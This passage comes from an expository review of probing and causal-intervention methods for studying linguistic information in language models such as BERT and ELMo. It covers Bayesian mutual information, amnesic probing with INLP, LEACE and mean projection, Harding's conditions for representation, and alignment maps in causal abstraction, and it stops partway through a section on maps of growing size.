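The Bayesian mutual information is 1 − 1.085, or about −0.085 bits, while the ordinary mutual information is zero. By its own beliefs, the reader would expect to gain 0.082 bits, because the entropy of a 2/3 to 1/3 split is only 0.918 bits.

Evidence can correct the mistake. If the reader treats its bias as one imaginary matching example, it starts with counts of 2 matches and 1 mismatch. After it sees 49 real matches and 49 mismatches, the counts are 51 and 50, and the loss falls below 0.0001 bits.

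Processing can help this reader even when the reader knows the right kind of function. In another of the paper's examples, the label depends on how far a number is above or below its long-run average, which the reader doesn't know. Subtracting the average from every number leaves mutual information unchanged, because adding the average back reverses the step. But the reader no longer has to estimate the average, so the processed numbers are more informative to this reader.

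As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the reader's prior allows for the true probabilities and some technical conditions hold. If the prior rules out the true probabilities, as a prior over linear probes does when the true relation is nonlinear, the measure instead approaches the usable information for the functions the prior allows. With no examples, a reader whose predictions do not yet depend on the representation gets zero bits from it.

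### Learning curves

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted Bayesian mutual information against the number of labelled examples, from one to a whole corpus. They tested part-of-speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For each task they ran 50 experiments, with linear probes or MLPs of random size, and compared BERT with fastText and with random vectors fixed for each word type. In English they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa.

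Probes extracted information about part of speech much more slowly from the random vectors than from fastText's, but in English the amounts were almost equal by the end of the curves. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so the curves differ only because the information is easier to extract from fastText's. In English, it was easiest to extract from ALBERT's vectors. In the other three languages, it was about equally easy to extract from multilingual BERT's and fastText's.

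On dependency labels, fastText gave positive information even with few examples, but BERT and related models gave negative information. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, since high-dimensional vectors and a weak prior let the reader find patterns in a few examples that do not hold in general. Part of the loss may also come from training only the single most probable set of weights, which tends to make overconfident predictions. A fully Bayesian reader would average over all plausible weights.

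The part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish, while the dependency-label curves were still rising. *Pareto Probing* had concluded that part of speech was too easy to be informative. Pimentel and Cotterell withdrew that conclusion because the task is hard enough to separate representations when labels are scarce.

The online code uses much the same learning curve. It adds up the number of bits needed to encode each new label as the reader learns, while Bayesian mutual information measures how well the reader predicts after a given number of labels. In the earlier example with 16 labels, the two representations needed 3.84 and 7.54 bits. If the uncertainty without a representation is 1 bit per label, the Bayesian values would be 0.68 and 0 bits after two labels, 0.85 and 0.26 after four, and 0.93 for both after eight. The final values are the same despite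 the difference in learning speed, so a researcher has to look at the whole curve. The codelength summarizes the curve in one number but doesn't show where two curves cross.

Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure because it settles at a finite value with unlimited data, whereas codelength keeps growing. Surplus description length also grows without limit if its target is the true entropy and the probe has continuous weights. A finite value is convenient when datasets differ in size, but for a sufficiently flexible reader it equals ordinary mutual information, which is the same for all representations that preserve the sentence. The measure distinguishes these representations only at smaller amounts of data, and the researcher has to decide which amounts matter.

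*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a newer measure, which defines the structural information in data as the number of bits needed to describe the model that gives the shortest description of the data under a computational limit. Randomly shuffled pixels have high entropy but almost none of this structure, because a reader with limited computation can learn nothing from them that helps it predict.

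### Choosing the reader

A breakdown of a probe's test loss helps to compare these definitions. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, write it as the sum of four parts:

test loss = H(T | R) + family limit + training error + sampling error

The family limit, H_V(T | R) − H(T | R), is the extra uncertainty that even the best probe in the family would leave. The training error is the further loss from not finding that probe. Usable information includes only the family limit, and training error is a nuisance when estimating it, whereas Bayesian mutual information includes both. For a very large family, such as all networks with BERT's architecture, the family limit is close to zero and training error is likely to dominate. An experiment with that family would therefore provide little evidence about usable information, even if it was designed to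 measure it.

None of the three definitions determines the family or the prior. Immer and colleagues let the data choose by selecting, for each representation, the probe with the highest Bayesian evidence, the average probability that its family gives to the observed labels:

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

where P stands for the probe's architecture and its prior over the weights θ. Suppose one family spreads its probability evenly over 4 possible ways of labelling a small dataset and another over 1,024. If the actual labels are among both, the simpler family gives them a probability of 1/4 and the more complex one 1/1,024. If only the complex family can produce them, it wins.

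The evidence is closely related to codelength. It is the probability of all the labels, which is the product of the probabilities of each label given those before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code whose reader undergoes a Bayesian update after every label, so the evidence covers the whole learning curve. Immer and colleagues approximate it around the trained weights. They differ from Voita and Titov mainly in letting each representation have the reader that suits it best.

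Evidence that favours a linear probe does not necessarily show that the representations store the answers linearly. On two sentence-level tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and judging whether one text follows from another, the evidence always favoured a linear probe, but it was scarcely higher for the representations than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that the probes mostly ignored their input and predicted the more common answer, which requires nothing more complex than a linear probe.

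Immer and colleagues also change the question to how much a representation helps a learner with a task, and they see no difference in principle between a probing task and any other application. Measuring this is a sensible way to choose between BERT and fastText for tagging Turkish. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know how BERT works, because the selected reader may have nothing in common with the parts of BERT that use the same vectors. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that a single number for the amount of bias is not enough to distinguish between competing explanations of how the bias arises.

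### A probe that copies the network's next component

Pimentel and colleagues proposed the architectural bottleneck principle, under which a probe should have the same form as the network component whose access to information the researcher wants to measure. The usable information is then the most that such a component could extract. Alain and Bengio's linear probes are a special case, since the last layer of a typical classifier is linear. The principle gives a reason for limiting the probe that doesn't depend on a general preference for simplicity.

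They applied it to attention heads, the components through which each position in a Transformer draws on the others. A head multiplies the vectors of words i and j by two trained matrices, K and Q, and gives the pair a score:

(K rᵢ)ᵀ (Q rⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The attentional probe has this form, and its matrices are the same size as those in the original model, but the researchers start K and Q at random values and train them to predict dependency trees. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of that product over all possible trees.

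In English, a sentence contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90 per cent, from layer 7 of BERT, 27.7 bits from layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 bits from layer 9 of RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained Transformer. The percentage is approximate because the 31.2-bit estimate is the best result from a larger neural parser. The pattern was similar for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

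Some earlier probes for syntax used one matrix in place of both K and Q, which gives a pair of words the same score in either direction. With this restriction, the best result in English was 23 bits. Both probes are simple by ordinary standards, but a researcher who preferred the simpler one would have underestimated what an attention head could extract by 5 bits.

The principle is harder to apply to part of speech in ELMo. Attention weights and dependency trees both link pairs of words, so a head's output translates naturally into a tree. No component of ELMo produces part-of-speech tags, so the researcher would have to add a step that converts a component's output into tags. The two layers also have different readers, since the second LSTM layer reads the vectors of layer 1, while a linear output layer reads those of layer 2 to predict words. Each layer's score would measure what its own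 reader could extract. Comparing the scores would therefore not hold the reader constant, whereas the conditional probing comparison of 0.22 against 0.20 does.

The probe has the same form as one of BERT's attention heads, but the two are not equivalent. The probe was trained on labelled trees to find syntax, whereas the heads were trained to help predict missing words. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's heads into the same formula, no single head came close to reproducing the trees, though the information might be spread across several heads. They therefore regard the 28.0 bits as an upper limit on the syntax that a head extracts, and do not know how far below it the real amount is.

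## Testing whether the model uses the information

Selectivity, codelength and usable information all describe what a probe can extract from a representation. Other researchers argued that extraction is the wrong test, because a network may ignore a property that a probe can easily extract. They proposed changing the representation and observing whether the network's output changes.

### Editing a network's state with a probe

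Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe to change a language model's verb predictions. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", it should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest", because the subject, "estimate", is singular. The test set had 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsensical variants, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The model gave the correct verb the higher probability in 78.1 per cent of the natural sentences and 70.7 per cent of the nonsensical ones.

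Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Averaged over positions in the sentence, a probe on the second layer's memory cell was correct 91 per cent of the time on sentences the model got right and 65 per cent on sentences it got wrong. The difference was already visible at the subject, long before the verb.

They then stopped the model just after the subject, measured how far each probe's prediction was from the true number, and moved the network's state h a small step in the direction that reduced this error L:

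h ← h − 0.5 ∇L

The model processed the rest of the sentence from the edited state. Accuracy rose to 85.4 per cent on the natural sentences and 75.6 per cent on the nonsensical ones. In the example about the official estimate, the model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the edit and a clearly lower one afterwards. The probabilities of the words in between hardly changed.

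The increase that Giulianelli and colleagues call large is about three more correct answers on 41 sentences. The gain of about 18 correct answers on the 369 nonsensical sentences is better evidence. A random disturbance would be unlikely to favour the correct verb, so the probe had found a direction that influences the model's choice. However, the edit adds information to the state, so the model's response to it is slightly weaker evidence than showing that the model depends on the information already there.

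### Properties that cannot help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a property was useless. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

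For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of the full dataset, matched in size. They then probed all the models for the three properties, using an MLP with 200 hidden units and sentences in which the properties did vary. The words that carried the property in the test sentences did not occur in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorised them. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50, for two LSTM encoders, one that averages its states and one that keeps only the last.

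| Encoder and word vectors | Tense: varied | Tense: constant | Subject number: varied | Subject number: constant | Object number: varied | Object number: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Last state, pretrained | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Average, trained from scratch | 63.8 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
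| Last state, trained from scratch | 63.9 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 63.9 | 62.0 |

Making a property useless for the inference task lowered the probe's accuracy by less than three points in every case. Starting from pretrained word vectors had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by roughly 16 to 20 points for tense and 9 to 12 points for subject and object number. A researcher could easily have credited this gain to the inference task. Even without pretrained vectors, the probes did better than chance.

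The control datasets were not perfectly uniform, because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser, and their rules agreed with the standard labels for tense only 89 per cent of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The model had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance.

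When Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the LSTM from 10 to 600 units, the smaller encoders kept less of the information the task did not require. Training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard what it does not need, so a good probe score cannot establish that the network needs the property. They consider a negative result more informative than a positive one.

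### Erasing a property from BERT

If a model uses a property, removing the property should make the model worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT's word prediction. It removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced for hiding attributes such as gender.

INLP starts by training a linear probe. If the probe has a single weight vector w, its prediction for a representation x depends only on the product w·x. The next step removes the part of x that lies along w:

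x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w·x is 10 and w·w is 25, so x′ is (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The product w·x′ is zero for every projected vector, so the probe gives them all the same score. When a probe has one weight vector per label, the projection removes all of those directions.

A new linear probe can often still predict the property from what remains, because several directions in the representation may each carry part of it. INLP therefore trains another probe on the projected vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats this until the latest probe's accuracy is no more than one percentage point above that of always guessing the most frequent label. For a set of 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

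Removing so much might harm the model whatever the directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they attached a short vector identifying the true label to each erased representation and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the damage. (They call this a control for selectivity, meaning that the removal affects only the intended property. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.)

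The table gives their results when BERT can see the word it has to predict. All figures except the number of directions are accuracies in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly on the corpus used for the first three properties and 94.0 per cent on the corpus used for the others.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction: random removal | Word prediction: property removed | Word prediction: true label restored |
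|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

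Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe can extract but the model does not seem to need. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer.

Removing the coarse tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. The errors were also the kind one would expect. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context alone, removing the tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3. In place of "and" and "of", it predicted words such as "rotate" and "say". BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the tags were removed.

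The evidence about dependency labels is much weaker. Removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing as many random directions lowered it by 82. When the words were hidden, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 4.7 per cent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs dependency information, although by their own rule there is no evidence that a model uses the information if a random control lowers accuracy by a similar amount.

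They also report that probe accuracy did not track a property's importance for word prediction, giving a rank correlation of 8.5, presumably a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure here, since a probe for named entities can score 86 per cent by always giving the same answer. After subtracting the accuracy of guessing the most common label, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss in word prediction is 0.77. The phrase boundary result shows that a probe can read a property the model does not need, but six properties are too few to show that readability and use are unrelated in general.

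### Ranking layers by use

Elazar and colleagues also erased the coarse tags from one layer at a time and let the rest of BERT run normally. When the words were hidden, erasing the tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract them accurately only in the last few layers. When the words were visible, erasing the tags did the most harm at layer 11, causing a loss of 41 points, although probes could extract them with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. Ranking layers by how much the model uses the tags therefore gives a different order from ranking them by how easily probes extract the tags, and the order depends on whether the words are hidden.

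The network may use the tags in an early layer even if erasing them there has only a small effect. When Elazar and colleagues erased the tags of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers could have rebuilt the tags from the nonlinear information that remained.

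The same problem would complicate a causal answer to the question about ELMo. One could erase part-of-speech information from layer 1 or layer 2 and measure how well ELMo still predicts words, though Elazar and colleagues did not run this experiment. Layer 2 could make up for some of what was erased from layer 1, but only the output step follows layer 2. Layer 2 might therefore appear more important only because no later layer can make up for the loss.

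### How removal can damage other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP removes whatever the probe relies on, which may not be the property. They prove that a probe may use features correlated with the property even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

The proof concerns classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two classes, as the linear probes in INLP are meant to do. To see the effect, suppose a representation has one number for a person's profession and one for gender, and the sign of each number indicates which profession or gender it is.

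| Person | Profession, gender | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| C | −1, 3 | −2, 2 |
| D | 1, −3 | 2, −2 |

A gender probe could rely on the second number alone, which would put the closest points, A and B, at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If the probe weights both numbers equally, it still classifies everyone correctly, and the distance grows to 1.41. Training for the widest margin therefore selects the direction that mixes both numbers, because profession happens to agree with gender for A and B.

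Projecting out this direction gives the last column. A classifier that predicts profession from the first number, and has never used gender, was right about all four people before the projection. Afterwards, the first number gives no information about the professions of A and B. A researcher applying the logic of amnesic probing would conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

Restoring the true label does not reveal the mistake at this stage. Adding 1 to the first number for A and C and subtracting 1 for B and D, according to their gender, makes its sign give everyone's profession correctly again. A retrained output layer could learn this rule and recover full accuracy. But INLP would continue, because gender is still readable for C and D. A second round removes the only remaining direction and leaves four zeros, and restoring the gender label would then not restore accuracy. Kumar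 and colleagues also prove the general result that each round typically shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can destroy everything in it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that the experiments behind such criticisms tested whether a model could learn to use a property again through further training, whereas amnesic probing tests whether an existing model already uses it. This is a fair point about the experiments, but the geometrical argument also applies without retraining, as with the profession classifier in the example.

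### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection, a later method, finds the directions to remove without training a probe. It takes the average vector for each label, subtracts the average of all the other vectors, and removes the resulting directions in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

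LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, comes with a guarantee. After erasure, no linear classifier can predict the property better than one that ignores the representation, and *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for achieving this with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states it as

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Reading from the right, the formula centres the vector and rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. P then picks out the part that correlates with the property, and the formula converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a property with two values, this removes at most one direction.

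In the example with four people, both methods remove all information about gender and leave the profession number unchanged. The average vectors for the two genders are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which differ only in the gender number. Mean projection sets that number to zero. LEACE changes it to the negative of the profession number, which gives no information about gender.

The example is favourable because profession is uncorrelated with gender across the four people. If most members of a profession had the same gender, the averages would also differ in the profession number, and any method that equalises the averages would have to change that number. Part of speech is likely to have this problem because it is correlated with many other things that help predict a word.

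LEACE also doesn't remove nonlinear traces. In an earlier example, a word was a noun if two components were equal and a verb if they differed. The average vector is zero for both tags, so LEACE would leave the representation unchanged, and an MLP could still read every tag. *Shielded Representations* (2023) erases information with a nonlinear probe instead, by following the gradients of a neural classifier. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may also do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to interpret.

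### Amnesic probing with better tools

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. In the table, the figure before the slash is word prediction accuracy after removing the property, and the figure after it is accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal is again 94.1 per cent.

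| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original results | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment with INLP but did not reproduce the original finding for the 45 tags, because removing random directions harmed the model more than removing the tags. They attribute this to chance in INLP's training. Their run removed 765 directions for these tags, compared with 585 in the original, and removing that many random directions was enough to severely impair the model.

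Mean projection removed only 45 directions for the same tags, and LEACE changed the vectors even less. Both still hurt word prediction considerably more than random removal did, but the losses were far smaller than Elazar and colleagues reported. Removing the 45 tags with LEACE lowered performance by 23 points, compared with 82 for INLP. Removing the 12 tags lowered it by 4 points, compared with 32. BERT's output seems to depend on part of speech, but most of the damage in the original experiment probably came from losing other information.

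However, the random control is now too easy to beat, because it changes the vectors much less than the removal it is supposed to match. In the version with hidden words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after removal, where 1 means no change in direction. It was 0.97 after random removal, but 0.86 when LEACE removed the 45 tags and 0.78 when mean projection did. A fairer control would change the vectors by the same amount as the removal it is compared with.

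The control that restores the true label gives additional support. It raised accuracy to about 97 per cent for all three properties under both methods, but only to between 87 and 97 per cent under INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, though they say that other runs gave similar results. They could not get the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so the original paper's most striking result, that BERT does not need the phrase boundaries that probes find, has not been checked in the same way.

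### Scoring the interventions themselves

Canby and colleagues measured the reliability of an intervention separately from its effect on the model. They used sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT has to predict "locks" or "lock". The intervention should change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", in the representation without affecting that of "keys". They checked this with two extra probes, trained on separate data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent.

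Completeness measures how close the first probe's prediction comes to the intended one. If the intervention is meant to change singular to plural, completeness is the probability p that the probe then gives to "plural". If the intervention is meant to erase number, the probe should give each option 50 per cent, and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. Selectivity here measures how little the other probe's prediction about "keys" changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

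The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE is another linear erasure method. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the vector to the other side of each probe's boundary. The last three methods follow the gradient of an MLP probe.

| Method | Change to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
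| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | reverses, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | reverses, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | reverses, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

A completeness of 0.33 for INLP corresponds to a probe that still assigns about 83 per cent probability to one answer. Nonlinear traces cannot fully explain this low score, because Canby and colleagues got very similar results when they checked the interventions with linear probes. They suspect a problem with erasure itself. Every English subject in these sentences is singular or plural, so no real sentence produces a representation without number, and the checking probes were not trained on anything like it. If so, the low scores partly reflect how the probes behave on unfamiliar vectors,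 and INLP may have erased more than its score suggests.

Reversing a property is also a more specific test of whether the model uses it. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6 per cent of the time. In most settings, AlterRep lowered this almost to zero, so BERT nearly always chose the form that agreed with the reversed number. General damage to the representation would more likely have left it choosing between the two forms at random.

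No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues tested only one model and one pair of properties, and they did not test a closed-form method such as LEACE. Their scores also depend on probes, so doubts about what can be inferred from a probe's prediction apply to the evaluation as well as to the intervention.

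### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines probing and intervention in an account of what it means for part of a network to represent a property. It draws three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science: the network's states must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and a state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

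A probe that succeeds on new data is enough to show that a model's state contains information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher reduces it, leaves the rest of the state unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. For example, removing information about grammatical number should make the model less sure whether to write "is" or "are". If the model instead starts writing "was", the intervention has probably damaged something else.

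It is hard to say when an intervention has reduced the information for the network, because the network contains no explicit probe. Harding answers that the intervention should reduce it for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read the state, while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties almost unchanged. The limits on probe size and form from the earlier dispute then serve to decide which probes are plausible substitutes, much as the architectural bottleneck principle does. A full test would involve endless probes and properties, so experiments can only approximate it.

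The third condition is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames this on BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, correcting the part of speech in BERT's state and changing nothing else should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The failure would be of a different kind if the state merely lacked information about part of speech.

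Giulianelli and colleagues' experiment comes close to meeting all three conditions for grammatical number. Their probes recovered number well from the second layer, which satisfies the information condition. The experiment did not include Harding's test of use, which requires erasing the information, but changing the encoded number altered the model's choice of verb in the expected way. The edit also fits the definition of a correction. When the model wrongly ranked "suggest" above "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003", moving its state towards "singular" fixed the error. But most of the model's errors remained, so either the edit was too weak or they had other causes.

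The weak point is the requirement to leave everything else unchanged. Giulianelli and colleagues showed that the probabilities of other words stayed about the same, but they did not probe the edited states for other properties. They also used a single probe for each part of the state. Harding suggests building the missing check into the edit, by moving the state h to minimise

CE(true label, g(h)) + Σ λᵢ CE(gᵢ(h₀), gᵢ(h))

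where CE is cross-entropy, g is the probe for the property, h₀ is the original state, the gᵢ are probes for other properties and the λᵢ set their importance. The first term pulls the state towards the correct label, and the others penalise any change in what the remaining probes predict.

Amnesic probing can test whether a model's state carries information about a property and whether the model uses that information. It can't test for misrepresentation, because erasing a property cannot show that the state had the wrong value. Harding also points out that INLP removes all linearly readable information when reducing it would be enough, which makes damage to other properties more likely. Elazar and colleagues' part-of-speech results, especially the replacement of conjunctions by nouns and verbs, therefore give some evidence of use but none about misrepresentation.

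Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task. It also objects that Harding's conditions make representation relative to a task, which limits how far the resulting explanations generalise. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues instead that error is essential to representation and that mutual information cannot account for it. The post adds that the error must be one by the system's own standards, but a language model that predicts its text well seems to make no mistake by those standards.

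Harding avoids this last problem by letting the researcher specify the task and what counts as doing it well. Verb agreement is an easier case than most because the rules of grammar and the model's training objective set the same standard. The model is trained to predict the word that actually comes next, so when it gives "suggest" a higher probability than "suggests" where the text has "suggests", it makes an error by both standards.

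## Why causal tests also need a complexity limit

Erasing or reversing a property shows whether a model's output depends on it. A method called causal abstraction tests the more detailed claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm and keeps each intermediate result somewhere in its internal state. To find out where, researchers train a function on the network's states, and they have to decide how complex this function may be. The same decision had divided researchers over probes.

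### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces, and a pair of different shapes matches a pair of different faces.

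An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects within each pair are equal, then checks whether the two results match. If the objects are A₁ to A₄, the variable B₁ is 1 when A₁ equals A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output is 1 when B₁ equals B₂.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network works this way. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, then copies the part of the state that supposedly holds B₁ from the source run into the base run and lets the base run continue. The table shows what the algorithm predicts.

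| Run | Inputs | B₁ | B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs give 0, but the mixed run should give 1. If the network also gives 1, this supports the claim that it uses B₁ as the algorithm does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct over many pairs of inputs.

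In a small network that Atticus Geiger and colleagues built by hand, B₁ is easy to find. One unit computes max(0, A₁ − A₂) and another computes max(0, A₂ − A₁), so both are zero exactly when A₁ equals A₂, and the researcher only has to copy the values of these two units. Trained networks usually spread each variable over many units. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues looked for the two-step algorithm in a network trained on this task. They could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of individual units, but found them after rotating the space of states.

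A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that translates the network's state into new variables. The researcher translates both the base and source states, copies one of the new variables from the source to the base, and translates the result back into a network state. For example, a map might replace the activations of two units with their sum and their difference. If the base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (1, 5), the sums are 4 and 6 and the differences are 2 and −4. Copying the sum from the source gives a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which translates back to the state (4, 2).

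Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search. They freeze the network and train the map by gradient descent until the network's output after each intervention matches the algorithm's prediction. The map therefore learns from answers the researcher supplies, as a probe does.

### A map that can align anything

Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that some map then aligns the network perfectly with any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

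- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer makes the network produce that output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the correct output for every ordinary input.

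The last condition limits the theorem to networks that can do the task. For those networks, perfect interchange intervention accuracy is not evidence of how they do it.

The proof constructs a map that gives every network state a different value on each of the map's new variables. This is possible because a network reaches only countably many states on actual inputs, while each variable can take any real value. Any one variable is then enough to identify the whole input, so whichever variable the researcher assigns to B₁ determines the value of B₁.

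After an interchange intervention, the variable for B₁ identifies the source, and the spare variables still identify the base. This combination does not occur in any ordinary run, so the map can translate it into any unused network state. In the example, the source is 0, 1, 1, 1 and the base is 1, 1, 0, 1. The algorithm predicts an output of 1, so the map translates the combination into a state from which the network outputs 1. An unused state is always available because the suitable states form a continuum and only countably many combinations need one. The full proof repeats this step for each layer.

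The map is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn each chosen state into an output. The argument resembles the 2020 equal-information theorem, which Pimentel also co-wrote. An unrestricted alignment map can recover both inputs and run the algorithm itself, just as an unrestricted probe can do the grammatical analysis itself. The map has even more freedom than the probe because it can also write states to the network, including ones the network would never reach on its own.

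### Random networks and maps of growing size

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can train it. Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest maps only selected individual units, the linear maps rotated the state, and the nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

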